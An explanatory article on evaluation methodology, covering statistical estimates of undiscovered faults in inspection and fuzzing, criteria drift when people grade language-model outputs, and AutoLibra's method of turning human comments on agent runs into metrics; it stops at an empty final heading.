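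How complete an answer looks depends heavily on the size of the unit being scored. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports that one of the leading runs scored 0.50 on vital nuggets and 0.80 on coverage of each question's sub-topics. Its answers touched on most of the sub-topics but left out many of the important facts.

### Estimating the total from two searches

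Pooling treats whatever nobody found as if it did not exist, whereas capture-recapture is a way to estimate how much was missed. Ecologists catch some of the fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If a third of the next catch is marked, the marked fish are probably about a third of all the fish in the lake. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* dates the method's introduction to software inspection to 1992. In that setting, the faults correspond to the fish and each inspector's findings to a catch.

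Suppose two evaluators examine a program separately. The first finds 20 faults and the second finds 15, of which 10 are on both lists. Together they have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 distinct faults. The first evaluator found 10 of the second's 15, or two thirds. If that evaluator also found two thirds of all the faults, the 20 are two thirds of the total:

$$\hat{N} = \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{20 \times 15}{10} = 30$$

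Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of faults that the first and second evaluators found, and $m$ is the number that both found. With an estimated total of 30, about five faults remain that neither evaluator has found.

The calculation assumes that the first evaluator was as likely to find the faults on the second's list as any others. Shared blind spots make this false. Suppose the program has 50 faults, and 20 of them appear only when someone uses a screen reader (software that reads the screen aloud). If neither evaluator uses one, both are searching among the other 30 faults. They could easily find 20 and 15, with 10 in common. The estimate would again be 30, which implies that five faults remain to be found, when there are actually 25. A milder version of this happens in almost any inspection, because both evaluators find the obvious faults, which increases the overlap and lowers the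 estimate. Dividing the work has the opposite effect. If one evaluator concentrates on the menus and the other on the file handling, they find few of the same faults and the estimate is too high.

The result also depends on which notes are judged to describe the same fault. If 12 faults are counted as shared instead of 10, the estimated total is 25 and two remain unfound. If eight are counted as shared, the estimate is 37.5 and about ten remain unfound.

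El Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, present the estimate as a way to decide whether a document needs another inspection. Two inspectors may be too few for this. *Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* found that with fewer than four, no version of the method was accurate enough, and the estimates were substantially too low. But adding inspectors does little to find problems that they all tend to miss. One person who relies on a screen reader would be more useful to this program than a fifth sighted inspector. Similarly, manual searchers found documents for TREC-8 that dozens of automatic runs had missed.

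### Estimating from what turned up only once

The other common method needs only one searcher, as long as that searcher takes many samples. The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* traces it to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, who worked on the German navy's Enigma cipher in the Second World War. Suppose a birdwatcher has noted 200 birds, and six species appear only once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next bird will be a new species is 6/200, or 3%. The reasoning is to treat a randomly chosen bird from the notes as if it had come last. In six cases out of 200, the notes contain no other bird of that species, so it would have been new.

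In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) applied this to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds huge numbers of generated inputs to another program to make it fail. Each input corresponds to a bird, and its path through the program's code corresponds to the species. Böhme ran the fuzzer AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used image library.

| | After 12 hours | After 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs tried | 63.6 million | 124.8 million |
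| Paths taken by exactly one input | 447 | 95 |
| Paths taken by exactly two inputs | 70 | 42 |
| Chance that the next input takes a new path | 7 in a million | 0.8 in a million |
| Expected wait for a new path | 1 min 36 s | 15 min 9 s |
| Estimated share of all paths found | 77.6% | 97.9% |

No input had crashed the library. A first crash would count as something new, so the chance that the next input causes a crash can't be greater than the chance that it discovers anything new. A tester can therefore estimate an upper limit on the remaining risk without having seen a failure.

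The last row of the table requires an estimate of the total number of paths. Böhme used a formula by the statistician Anne Chao:

$$\hat{S} = S + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2}$$

Here $S$ is the number of paths found so far, $f_1$ the number that exactly one input took, and $f_2$ the number that exactly two took. The full formula has another factor, which is practically 1 for so many inputs. After 12 hours, the estimate is 4,944 + 447²/140, or about 6,370 paths.

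Estimates of a total are much less reliable than estimates of the chance of finding something new. After 24 hours, the formula gave a total of about 5,200 paths, but by the end of the week the fuzzer had found 5,392. In *Reachable Coverage*, Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) tested seven such formulas on six real programs and found that underestimates like this are typical. They call them "false peaks". On the video tool ffmpeg, the fuzzer had reached an average of 15,296 blocks of code after a day, and the formulas predicted a final total between 15,362 and 17,237. After a week, it had reached 22,555.

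This is partly because the chance of finding something new can be small no matter how many things remain to be found. The birdwatcher's 3% could come from three species with a 1% chance each or from 3,000 very rare ones, and a sample of 200 birds isn't enough to tell which. Chao therefore proposed the formula as a lower bound. An evaluator who uses a calculation like this to report that "about five faults remain" should instead say "at least five", and even that assumes the search was random.

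### The assumptions in Böhme's method

Böhme's estimates apply only to what the fuzzer can reach. If it generates only small files, its results provide no evidence about large ones. Böhme compares this to a net that misses any species smaller than its mesh. The estimates also depend on the tool that detects failures. AFL ran with a tool that detects memory errors, so the tool would have missed a picture decoded in the wrong colours, however many inputs the fuzzer tried.

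The method also assumes that the chance of finding each thing stays roughly the same throughout the search. Many fuzzers violate this assumption by design, because they keep inputs that found something new and generate variations of them. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) showed that the ordinary estimators then substantially understate the remaining risk. A tester who relies on them may need to run the fuzzer orders of magnitude longer to reach the estimated level of safety. Human evaluators also search this way. For example, after finding one broken link, they look harder at the other links.

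The ordinary estimator can also fail when discoveries come in clusters. In an example from *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025), the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used part of a program, and the number of code elements reached by only one input jumps from 4 to 1,021. The ordinary estimator divides this number by the 100 inputs and gives 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the inputs that reached at least one element that no other input reached. There are three, so their estimate is 3%. On eight real programs, their method's typical error was a fifth of the ordinary estimator's.

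### When to stop looking

The simplest rule is to stop when nothing new has turned up for a while. This rule would have misled Böhme at both points in the table. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had found its last new path almost 18 minutes earlier, although it was finding one every minute and a half on average. After 24 hours, it had found its last new path 31 seconds earlier, but the expected wait for another was 15 minutes.

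A better rule is to set an acceptable chance of a new discovery and stop when the estimated chance falls below it. Lee and Böhme found that the ordinary estimator would make a tester waste seven times as long as theirs before stopping. A tester can also watch the rate of discovery directly. *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing* (2024) gives the example of stopping when the fuzzer reaches fewer than 10 new branches of code in 15 minutes. Software inspectors can use capture-recapture to estimate how many faults remain, and inspect again if the number is too high.

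A newer proposal is to keep searching until the number of things seen exactly once has fallen to the number seen exactly twice, and only then to trust an estimate of the total. After a day, libjpeg-turbo had 95 paths seen once and 42 seen twice, so this rule would have kept the fuzzer running, and about 300 more paths did turn up. The mathematical proof covers only the case where everything is equally easy to find, which is far from true of code. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing* (Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, 2026) is a plan, published before there were any results, to test the rule on programs whose true totals are known.

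Under all these rules, somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A tester might stop when the risk reaches one in a thousand for a leaflet, but continue until it is well below one in a million for an image library that many browsers use.

### Counting criteria

Some of this also applies to a list of criteria. Suppose the library's evaluator watches 40 members use a leaflet and writes down every problem they have. Three of the members have a problem that nobody else has. By Lee and Böhme's method of counting, the chance that the next member will reveal a new problem is about 3/40, or 8%. The evaluator can reasonably use this estimate to decide whether to invite more people, but it applies only to members like those 40. If they all came on weekday mornings, the estimate is of little use for people who work then.

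To make this estimate, the evaluator must have recorded who had which problem. Few studies of language models' mistakes publish an equivalent record. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that existing catalogues report how many types of failure the researchers found, but not how that number grew as they examined more failures. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the list was nearly complete or still growing when the study ended.

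An evaluator can divide criteria as finely as they like, and this changes the estimate of how many are missing. In the capture-recapture example, suppose someone splits in two each of the ten faults that only the first evaluator found. That evaluator now has 30 faults, the estimated total becomes 30 × 15 / 10 = 45, and the number still missing doubles from five to ten, although nobody has found a new fault. Counting members instead of problems gives some protection, because splitting one member's problem into five still leaves one member. But if two members had the same problem and the evaluator records it as two variants, each now has a problem that no other member shares, and the estimate could rise to 5/40. Someone who wrote "finds the leaflet confusing" for every problem would get an estimate of zero. Whoever does the counting should decide before starting how finely to describe problems,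 and keep to that decision.

*Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) avoided most of this difficulty by counting theorems. It repeatedly asked language models to name theorems and estimated how many more each model could have named, which changed the models' ranking. Theorems have established names, so it is usually clear when two answers refer to the same one. But criteria often overlap without being the same, like "explains how to return a book early" and "explains what happens when a loan runs out".

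These estimates also count every criterion equally, though some matter more than others. *The Architecture of Errors* recommends weighting each type of failure by how many actual failures it accounts for. This helps with common problems but not with rare, serious ones. For example, a wrong telephone number for login help affects only the few members whose login fails, but it may leave them unable to borrow anything.

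The largest difference is that a TREC assessor can recognise a relevant document on reading it, and a fuzzer's error detector can detect a memory error when one occurs, but an evaluator who is still discovering the criteria may see a fault without recognising it. Millions of random commands could have made the git program write outside its repository many times, and a tester who wasn't checking for that would have recorded nothing new. There is also no list of all possible criteria to sample at random, as there is for documents. An evaluator can measure a list's coverage against a complete set of people's comments, but even that set contains only what those people thought to mention. If the last 20 leaflets suggested no new criteria, the evaluator has probably found most of the criteria that their method can find. Asking someone with different experience to read five of the same leaflets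 would test the list better than reading another 20.

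## People who find their criteria while grading

People need criteria to grade a result, but they often discover their criteria only by grading. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this effect criteria drift after watching nine people use a tool called EvalGen. They concluded that it is "impossible to completely determine evaluation criteria prior to human judging" of a language model's outputs. Their study is good evidence that criteria change during grading, but much weaker evidence that this change is unavoidable.

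### How EvalGen chooses its checks

Developers who run one prompt on hundreds or thousands of inputs can't read every output, so they rely on automatic checks. EvalGen is designed to find checks that agree with the developer's judgment. GPT-4 reads the prompt and proposes pass-or-fail criteria, and the developer edits the list. GPT-4 then writes candidate checks for each criterion, which are short programs or instructions for a judge model. While the candidates run, the developer marks some outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that agrees best with those marks.

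Coverage, in this study, is the share of bad outputs that fail at least one check. The false failure rate is the share of good outputs that fail at least one. A set of checks that failed everything would have perfect coverage and be useless, so Shankar and colleagues combine the two numbers into a score they call alignment:

$$\text{alignment} = \frac{2 \times C \times (1 - F)}{C + (1 - F)}$$

Here $C$ is coverage and $F$ is the false failure rate. The useless set scores zero. But coverage doesn't show whether a check found the right fault. If a product description wrongly repeats a customer's complaint and is also too long, it counts as caught even if only the length check fails it.

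Before the user study, the researchers compared EvalGen with SPADE, an earlier tool that generates both criteria and checks without anyone's input on what matters. In the medical task, GPT-3.5 Turbo had to extract details such as symptoms from 84 transcripts of calls between doctors and patients, without revealing personal information. In the product task, it wrote descriptions of 100 Amazon products. Two of the researchers graded all the outputs.

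| | Medical: EvalGen | Medical: SPADE | Product: EvalGen | Product: SPADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs | 27 of 84 | 27 of 84 | 49 of 100 | 49 of 100 |
| Checks | 3 | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| Coverage | 33% | 33% | 73% | 49% |
| False failure rate | 10% | 10% | 39% | 39% |
| Alignment | 48% | 48% | 66% | 54% |

On the product task, EvalGen caught about 36 of the 49 bad descriptions and SPADE caught about 24, although EvalGen used fewer than half as many checks. Each tool also wrongly rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. On the medical task, EvalGen again used fewer checks, but each tool missed about 18 of the 27 bad outputs, which is a poor result when a common fault was leaking personal information.

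EvalGen did better with only 16 grades per task, while SPADE had all of them. EvalGen's advantage probably came from better criteria and more sensible checks. For example, one of SPADE's checks searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used a judge model to check whether the description was entirely positive. But the researchers supplied EvalGen's criteria, and two of the researchers had read every output to produce the grades, so the comparison can't show how well someone would choose criteria without having read the outputs.

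### Nine practitioners and a hundred tweets

The nine participants in the user study all had experience building products with language models. Each used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The supplied prompt had GPT-3.5 Turbo pick out up to three well-known entities, such as people or companies, from each of 100 tweets and describe each entity in a sentence. Each entity had to be one that a reference work like Wikipedia would include, and the model was not to "extract hashtags as entities". Participants could change the prompt, and one switched to a different task.

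Five participants wanted to add criteria when they came across new kinds of bad output. EvalGen didn't let them go back to the list during grading, so they would have had to finish the round and start another. The same five also reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two of them had a criterion that entities should be proper nouns, and at first marked an output as bad if any entity wasn't. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

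Another participant noticed that the model sometimes copied a hashtag such as #Nike and sometimes wrote "Nike" without the symbol, and began to wonder whether leaving out the symbol was acceptable. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said.

Two participants disagreed about what the model should do when Nike appeared only as a hashtag. One wanted it left out, and the other wanted it listed without the # symbol. EvalGen gave both the same program, which checked for the # character, so it suited only the second. Participants gave an average rating of 3.8, on a scale from 1 to 7, for how well the checks matched their grades.

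One of the two who relaxed the proper-noun rule also twice said they had marked an output as bad only to be consistent with earlier grades. A teacher marking exams might do the same out of fairness, but EvalGen treats marks as evidence of what its user wants, so those two marks would have steered it towards checks the user didn't believe in.

### Would better preparation have been enough?

Shankar and colleagues recruited the first nine suitable people who answered a Twitter post about validating automatic evaluators. Even in a random sample, five out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 21% to 86%. We therefore can't estimate from this study how common criteria drift is, but it does show that experienced people can change their criteria within 40 minutes.

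The study can't prove that nobody can fully determine the criteria beforehand, because each missed criterion shows only that one person's list was incomplete. The claim is probably still true of most open-ended tasks, since there is so much to test that even a very long list will omit something. But an evaluator needs to know how many important criteria they would miss after preparing properly, and the participants in this study had prepared very little. Most started from GPT-4's suggestions and added one or two criteria of their own, for a task the researchers had given them. Some of the drift may have happened only because they were still getting to know the task.

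For example, anyone who read the prompt beside a tweet containing #Nike could have noticed the question about hashtags before the model produced any output. "Do not extract hashtags as entities" can mean either dropping only the # symbol or leaving out the name too.

Participants generally looked through the table of 100 outputs before they opened EvalGen, which counts against this objection. They had seen plenty of examples when they chose their criteria, and five still changed their minds, including one who had graded some outputs before choosing any criteria. A quick look evidently isn't enough, perhaps because people can skim past an odd output without deciding whether it is acceptable. But because participants had already seen outputs, the study can't show what criteria they would have written without seeing any.

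Shankar and colleagues doubt that the criteria would have settled if people had graded for another hour or two, because the participants were adapting their criteria to the model's behaviour, and new behaviour could prompt further changes. They compare this to the law, where new cases keep testing old standards, and to a US Supreme Court justice's remark in a 1964 obscenity case that he knew it when he saw it. The argument is plausible, but the study didn't test it, since the participants didn't have time for many rounds. Courts also follow precedent, which is roughly what the participant who graded for consistency was doing.

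### Criteria written before and after seeing outputs

Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024), in *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, made the comparison that the EvalGen study lacked. They recruited five dietitians and five mathematics teachers as experts, and ten lay users who had previously had help with diet or maths. Each person read three requests in their field, such as a question about a breakfast cereal, and wrote criteria for a good answer. Participants then read three answers to each request, from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, and revised or added criteria. Five language models went through the same steps.

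All the groups wrote or revised about as many criteria after reading the answers as they had written before. The experts' later criteria were often of a different kind. Before reading, the dietitians wrote detailed criteria from their professional knowledge, such as limits on added sugar, but none about whether the answer was easy to understand. Afterwards they produced an average of 4.2 criteria about ease of understanding.

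This supports Shankar and colleagues' finding that people add and refine criteria once they see outputs. But the dietitians may not have needed the outputs, because the lay users thought of some of the same things without them. Before reading any answers, the lay users in nutrition wrote an average of 0.6 criteria about understandability and 1.8 about visual formatting, both of which the dietitians raised only afterwards. Inviting a client to the first meeting would have produced some of the criteria that the dietitians seemed to discover.

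Extra time may explain some of the rest. Participants spent about 10 minutes on each request and then about 15 minutes on the answers, when they were told to refine their criteria or add new ones. No group spent the second period thinking about the request without seeing answers. A study with such a group could show how much the answers contributed.

### Discovery or accommodation

Szymanski and colleagues ask whether they were seeing genuine criteria drift or "overfitting", the machine-learning term for learning the quirks of the examples instead of a general rule. Their study has examples of both. When one answer about weight loss recommended the paleo diet and carb cycling, a dietitian responded with a criterion that ruled out both. The objection came from professional judgment and would apply to any answer that recommended them.

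In another case, a dietitian read an answer that began by saying a cereal was a poor choice for the person asking, and added a criterion that answers should say so "right away". The preference is reasonable, but it came from the way that answer happened to be arranged. Another dietitian asked for a bulleted list of foods, which is hard to justify as a requirement because an answer can give the same advice in sentences. This request resembles the diagram that the library's evaluator might copy from leaflet B.

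The language models were more prone to this than the people. They tended to turn whatever an answer contained into a criterion and didn't add criteria for what was wrong or missing. One model set a criterion that answers should explain how refined grains relate to the glycaemic index (a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar), while a dietitian wanted the term left out. When a student asked for a hint, a teacher wanted the answer to stop after the first step, but a model set a criterion that it should break down the steps that followed.

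The relaxed proper-noun rule from the EvalGen study is harder to classify. The prompt had asked for entities that Wikipedia would include, and Wikipedia has articles about coffee and football. The original criterion was therefore stricter than the request, and there was good reason to drop it. But "most" doesn't follow from the request either, because common nouns are either acceptable in any number or not acceptable at all. The new threshold seems to have been chosen to fit what GPT-3.5 Turbo usually produced. If an evaluator adjusts the standard this way for each new model, every model will do reasonably well.

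To prevent such accommodation, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write their criteria before seeing any outputs. If the budget allows, the experts should return later to look carefully for errors and omissions, instead of quickly scoring or ranking the outputs. Lay users can contribute during ordinary usability tests. The proposal is sensible, but Szymanski and colleagues did not test whether the resulting criteria lead to more reliable scores.

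*LLJ Cards* (2026), a guide to documenting evaluations that use judge models, also starts from the goal. An evaluator should first define the quality to be measured, then take criteria from earlier work by experts, and explain how they validated any new ones. Evaluators can still find a criterion while grading, but they need a better reason for keeping it than that one output suggested it. The dietitian's bulleted list would probably not qualify. *LLJ Cards* also acknowledges that the chosen criteria may not capture every part of the quality.

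A tool called Attune takes the opposite approach and derives criteria from the material it will score, such as student essays. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), participants found these criteria exhaustive and deleted only a few, which were too specific or overlapped with others. This may mean that reading the material thoroughly beforehand leaves little to discover later, but people can also easily approve of a list without noticing what it omits. In the EvalGen study, eight of the nine participants were pleasantly surprised by the criteria that GPT-4 suggested, and at least four of those eight later wanted to add more.

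### When the evaluator's reaction comes first

In all these studies, a new criterion often started as a reaction. Szymanski and colleagues asked participants to note what they liked and disliked, and many then struggled to turn their reactions into clear statements that someone else could apply. One EvalGen user said that people "know a bad output when they see it". Another valued being able to comment on bad outputs before settling the criteria, because explaining what was wrong helped put the criteria into words.

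For some qualities, such as clarity, a person's reaction is direct evidence. If a client can't follow a dietitian's explanation, it is unclear to that client, even if it meets the rubric's criteria. But an expert's dislike of an unusual diet is only a reason to check the clinical evidence, because the diet may be safe.

Reactions can also mislead. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people judging language models' answers relied on surface features such as length and the number of references, and reduced several separate criteria to a few intuitive impressions. Their judgments also drifted and diverged from one round to the next. Some gave an answer the same score for different reasons. For instance, one found it out of date and another found it incomplete. If these evaluators had written down new criteria while grading, they might well have included "cites plenty of sources", which would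 have rewarded answers that looked thorough, including some with unnoticed errors.

### Changed criteria and unsteady grades

A person who grades the same output twice and gives different grades may have changed their criteria, or may just be inconsistent. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. In each round, each researcher rated six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea. The human-written idea was the same in both rounds, but the researchers weren't told this. They gave each idea an overall score from 0 to 10 and rated it on eight qualities, including originality and clarity.

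On average, people scored the repeated idea 0.44 points higher the second time, a difference small enough to be chance. Individual scores changed much more. Each person's two scores agreed only moderately (0.59, where 1 would be perfect), and only a change of more than about 4.4 points could confidently be counted as a real change of opinion. The weight people gave to each of the eight qualities did not change significantly.

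Despite its title, this study is better evidence that scores are unsteady than that they shift in one direction. It also can't show whether people discover new criteria, because all the participants used the same eight qualities and couldn't add others. But it does give a reason not to treat every changed grade as a changed criterion. This objection is weaker against the EvalGen study, because its participants thought aloud and often said what they wanted to change.

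Unsteady scores can also make a system appear to improve. After the first round, Zhang, Wang and Chen tuned a judge model to the researchers' ratings and used it to choose the AI-generated ideas for the second. The second set scored 0.29 points higher than the first, but the unchanged idea's score had risen by 0.44. When they subtracted each person's change on that idea, the improvement became a loss of 0.16 (95% confidence interval −0.77 to 0.45). The tuning may still have helped a little, but the study gives no good evidence that it did.

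Hidden repeats can also help to distinguish drift from inconsistency. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) studies a stylistic habit in research papers. Two annotators labelled examples of the habit, partly by whether they found them annoying. Annoyance depends purely on the reader's reaction, so no specification could have settled the labels beforehand. Each annotator unknowingly labelled 80 examples twice. One gave the same label both times for 61 of the examples, and the other did so for 67.

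The first annotator switched labels to "annoying" three times and away from it four times, which looks like ordinary inconsistency. The second switched to it twice and never away from it. This annotator also used the label more in the later of two batches, for 10.0% of the examples from 2026 papers, up from 5.6%. The increase suggests that the annotator's standard changed between the two days of labelling, though two switches are too few to confirm it. Because the examples came in random order, such a change should affect all groups of papers about equally, so comparisons between groups are safer than the percentages themselves.

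The EvalGen study could have used the same method by showing participants some earlier outputs again without telling them. A participant who had relaxed the proper-noun rule would probably have passed some outputs they had failed before. They could not have deliberately matched their old grades unless they remembered the outputs. The repeats would have shown that the standard had changed, but not whether the new one was better.

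## Deriving an agent's metrics from people's comments

People often know what they dislike about an output before they can state it as a criterion. In *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2026), people read through what an AI agent did and comment on whatever strikes them, and language models turn the comments into criteria, called metrics. The method then compares the metrics with the comments to check how well they reflect what people said, but this doesn't show whether people commented on everything that mattered.

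### From a remark to a metric

In one task, a web-browsing agent had to compare the iPhone 14 Pro with the iPhone 15 Pro. It clicked an "iPhone" tab and then "iPhone 16 Pro Max". Someone who read the record of this run commented that the agent had not used the drop-down menu to choose the 14 or 15 Pro.

AutoLibra collects one comment per run, which takes a person less than five minutes. Commenters have to name specific things the agent did well or badly, because general praise such as "The agent is good at solving the task" doesn't point to any behaviour.

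GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, splits each comment into separate remarks, usually one or two, and finds the part of the run that each remark refers to. It records the behaviour, the person's opinion of it, and whether that opinion is positive or negative. For the iPhone remark, the behaviour is selecting the iPhone 16 Pro Max, and the opinion, which is negative, is that the task named other models.

Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, then groups remarks about similar behaviour, putting praise and complaints together. One complaint is about another run, in which the agent had to search for climbing gear and sort it by price. The agent typed the right search but didn't use the drop-down menu for sorting. This complaint resembles the iPhone one because in both runs the agent failed to use the right control on the page. The group containing both complaints becomes a metric called "Element Interaction Accuracy",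 which measures whether the agent uses the correct links, buttons and text boxes. The metric consists of that definition and lists of good and bad examples from the runs.

Zhu and colleagues first tried a standard statistical clustering method, but it mostly grouped the comments by task. They therefore told o3-mini to group only very similar behaviours and not to limit a metric to one website.

Finally, a judge model rates every run on every metric as +1, −1 or "not applicable". A metric's score is the share of +1 ratings among the runs to which it applies. For example, a metric about search terms excludes runs without searches, so the denominator varies between metrics.

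### Coverage and redundancy

To test a set of metrics, GPT-4o compares the judge model's positive and negative answers, here called judgements, with people's remarks about the same runs. It matches praise only with positive judgements and complaints only with negative ones. Two measures follow:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{remarks that match a judgement}}{\text{all remarks}} \qquad \text{redundancy} = \frac{\text{judgements that no remark matches}}{\text{all judgements}}$$

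In an example from the paper, the agent had to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, and it saved a chicken stew. The person who commented made two remarks. One was that the recipe contained no chicken breast or quinoa, and the other was that the agent had found it efficiently. The judge model made four judgements:

| Judgement | Matching remark |
|---|---|
| The search query was correct (+1) | None |
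| The agent used the correct buttons (+1) | None |
| The agent should have chosen a different recipe (−1) | None |
| A recipe without quinoa is not what the user wanted (−1) | No chicken breast or quinoa |

The remark about efficiency has no match because the judge model marked the efficiency metric "not applicable". Coverage for this run is 1 out of 2, or 50%, and redundancy is 3 out of 4, or 75%. Over all the runs, this set of metrics had 82% coverage and 75% redundancy.

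The judgement about buttons comes from the metric that the iPhone remark helped create. That judgement counts as redundant here only because the commenter didn't mention the buttons.

The name "redundancy" is therefore slightly misleading. Redundancy rises when two metrics measure the same thing, because GPT-4o matches each remark with only one judgement, but it also rises when a judgement is correct but covers something the commenter left out. With two remarks and four judgements, at least half the judgements will count as redundant, however good the metrics are. High redundancy is partly due to how little people write, so longer comments would probably lower it without any change to the metrics.

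### Choosing the number of metrics

As a set of metrics grows, its coverage rises and then levels off, while its redundancy tends to keep rising. AutoLibra generates 20 sets of 4 to 13 metrics each, keeps those whose coverage is within one percentage point of the best, and picks the one with the lowest redundancy. It then repeats the search with up to two metrics more or fewer than the chosen set until coverage and redundancy stop changing, normally within three rounds.

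Suppose a set of five metrics covers 80% of the remarks, a set of eight covers 87.5% and a set of twelve covers 88%. The rule discards the set of five. It then chooses the set of eight if that set has lower redundancy than the set of twelve, as it probably does. In practice, coverage levelled off at six to ten metrics. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, but none gave better results.

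### How well the metrics matched the comments

The comments came from two groups. For CoGym, in which agents work with people, Zhu and colleagues used 197 runs that the agents' users had commented on in an earlier study. Five of the paper's authors wrote the comments for the other tasks, covering 100 runs each of Sotopia, which tests social interaction, and of WebArena and WebVoyager, which test web browsing.

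The best coverage was 88% on the two web benchmarks and 60% on Sotopia, where the tasks are more varied. Removing the examples from each metric reduced coverage by as much as 30% on CoGym.

Zhu and colleagues held out a random 20% of the runs when they derived the metrics. Coverage was less than 5% lower for remarks about those runs than for remarks about the rest, so the metrics apply beyond the comments they came from. But a benchmark with 100 runs has only 20 held-out runs, with perhaps 30 remarks about them. If the metrics covered 26 of those 30 remarks, their true coverage could be between about 69% and 96%. A small drop on one benchmark is therefore weak evidence that the metrics generalize, though the small drops on all four benchmarks strengthen it.

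People also checked the models' work, using 40 examples of each step from each of five benchmarks:

| Step | Fully correct on average | Range across benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Tying remarks to behaviour | 95% | 93–98% |
| Judging runs | 92% | 85–100% |
| Matching remarks with judgements | 90% | 83–98% |

The lowest figure, 83%, was for matching on WebVoyager. Coverage there was 88%, but that number is inexact because it depends on the matching. Nobody directly checked the grouping of remarks into metrics, because there were more than 400 remarks. Good coverage is indirect evidence that the groups are sensible, but another grouping of the same remarks might have had equally good coverage.

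Zhu and colleagues also compared the metrics with lists written by the benchmarks' creators. On CoGym, AutoLibra's nine metrics fitted into the creators' five categories of failure. On WebVoyager, the creators had classed 44% of failures as "navigation stuck". AutoLibra replaced this category with four narrower metrics, including one for recovering from errors and one for unnecessary steps, which are more useful to a developer than "stuck". It also added metrics for search strategy and for the quality of the final summary, and the judge model found faults in these in 7% and 18% of runs respectively.

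### Adding metrics as the agent improves

An agent makes different mistakes as it improves. For example, an agent that wanders at random never gets far enough to fail at the last step of a puzzle, so nobody comments on that step. AutoLibra therefore collects new comments after each round of improvement and gives the model the new remarks along with the existing metrics. The model can add metrics or add examples to old ones, but it must not change the old definitions. Zhu and colleagues compare this to software teams keeping old tests when they add new features. They found that deriving a fresh set of metrics each time covered just as many remarks, but they kept the old metrics for consistency.

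An earlier version of the paper (Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues, 2025) applied this process to Baba Is AI, a puzzle game in which the player changes the rules by pushing blocks of words around. Breaking up the words "wall is stop", for example, lets the player walk through walls. In each round, two authors rewrote the prompt of an agent based on GPT-4o to improve its scores on the metrics. They used comments on 18 runs of six puzzles and held out the other 34 puzzles.

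| | Original agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metrics so far | 4 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Coverage | 65% | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| Redundancy | 58% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| Held-out puzzles solved | 33% | 40% | 44% | 53% |

With one or two remarks per run, the rise in coverage from 85% to 92% may amount to only two or so remarks.

The final metric, about handling objects that can't move, did not exist until round 3, but the paper reports a score on it for every version of the agent, starting at 64.9% for the original. The scores are therefore comparable across versions, unless the examples changed between rounds. The model could add examples, which affect what the judge model counts as good or bad, so a score could change through something like criteria drift even if the definitions stayed the same. An evaluator can prevent this by keeping the examples the same too.

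The improvement on the held-out puzzles is substantial, but the metrics may not account for all of it. The experts who rewrote the prompt could examine the agent's runs and might have improved the prompt without metrics. A second experiment in the same paper offers a more useful comparison, between two ways of choosing a web agent's runs for further training. Over three rounds of training on the 10% of runs that scored highest on the metrics, the agent's success rate on WebVoyager rose from 34.8% to 39.7%. Training on runs that a judge model rated as successful brought no significant improvement.

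In the 2026 version, a language model rewrote the prompt. The agent, now based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, improved its success rate in Baba Is AI by about 20%, again with comments on only six of the 40 puzzles. But its performance dipped in the third stage, when it began to overthink. Higher scores on the metrics had helped until then, but they don't guarantee that the agent will solve more puzzles.

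### Faults that nobody mentions

Coverage of 88% means that the metrics matched 88% of what people chose to mention. If no commenter notices a fault, it never enters the denominator, so coverage can reach 100% without a metric for it. Capture-recapture has the same weakness when both inspectors overlook the same faults. Holding out some comments doesn't solve this, because the same people wrote them. It tests whether the metrics suit new runs, not whether they would suit new people.

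In the benchmarks where the authors wrote the comments, the metrics may miss what ordinary users care about. An expert might remark that an agent recovered well from an error, while an ordinary user might care more that it took ten minutes or bought the wrong size. The 2025 version acknowledges that the authors are experts in AI agents and that they didn't study how this affected the metrics. It also acknowledges that the metrics may reflect the biases of the language models that derived them.

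AutoLibra missed some of the categories on the creators' lists. For example, it derived no metric for Sotopia's "Relationship" or "Social Rules". Zhu and colleagues explain that these categories describe rare behaviours. But a rare breach of a social rule could be worse than common clumsy dialogue, and a method that learns from 100 short comments will tend to find the clumsy dialogue.

WebVoyager had attributed 25% of failures to visual grounding, roughly the ability to connect what the agent sees on a page with the right element. AutoLibra has no metric for this. Its commenters read the runs as text, without screenshots, so they could hardly have remarked on such failures. The agents also worked from text, so they may not have made these errors. Coverage would have been the same 88% whether or not they did.

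A developer can look for such gaps by comparing the metrics with a list made by another method, or by checking them against comments from a different group of people. If the metrics cover a much smaller share of the new group's comments, the first group probably overlooked something.

### Faults that people missed and the judge model found

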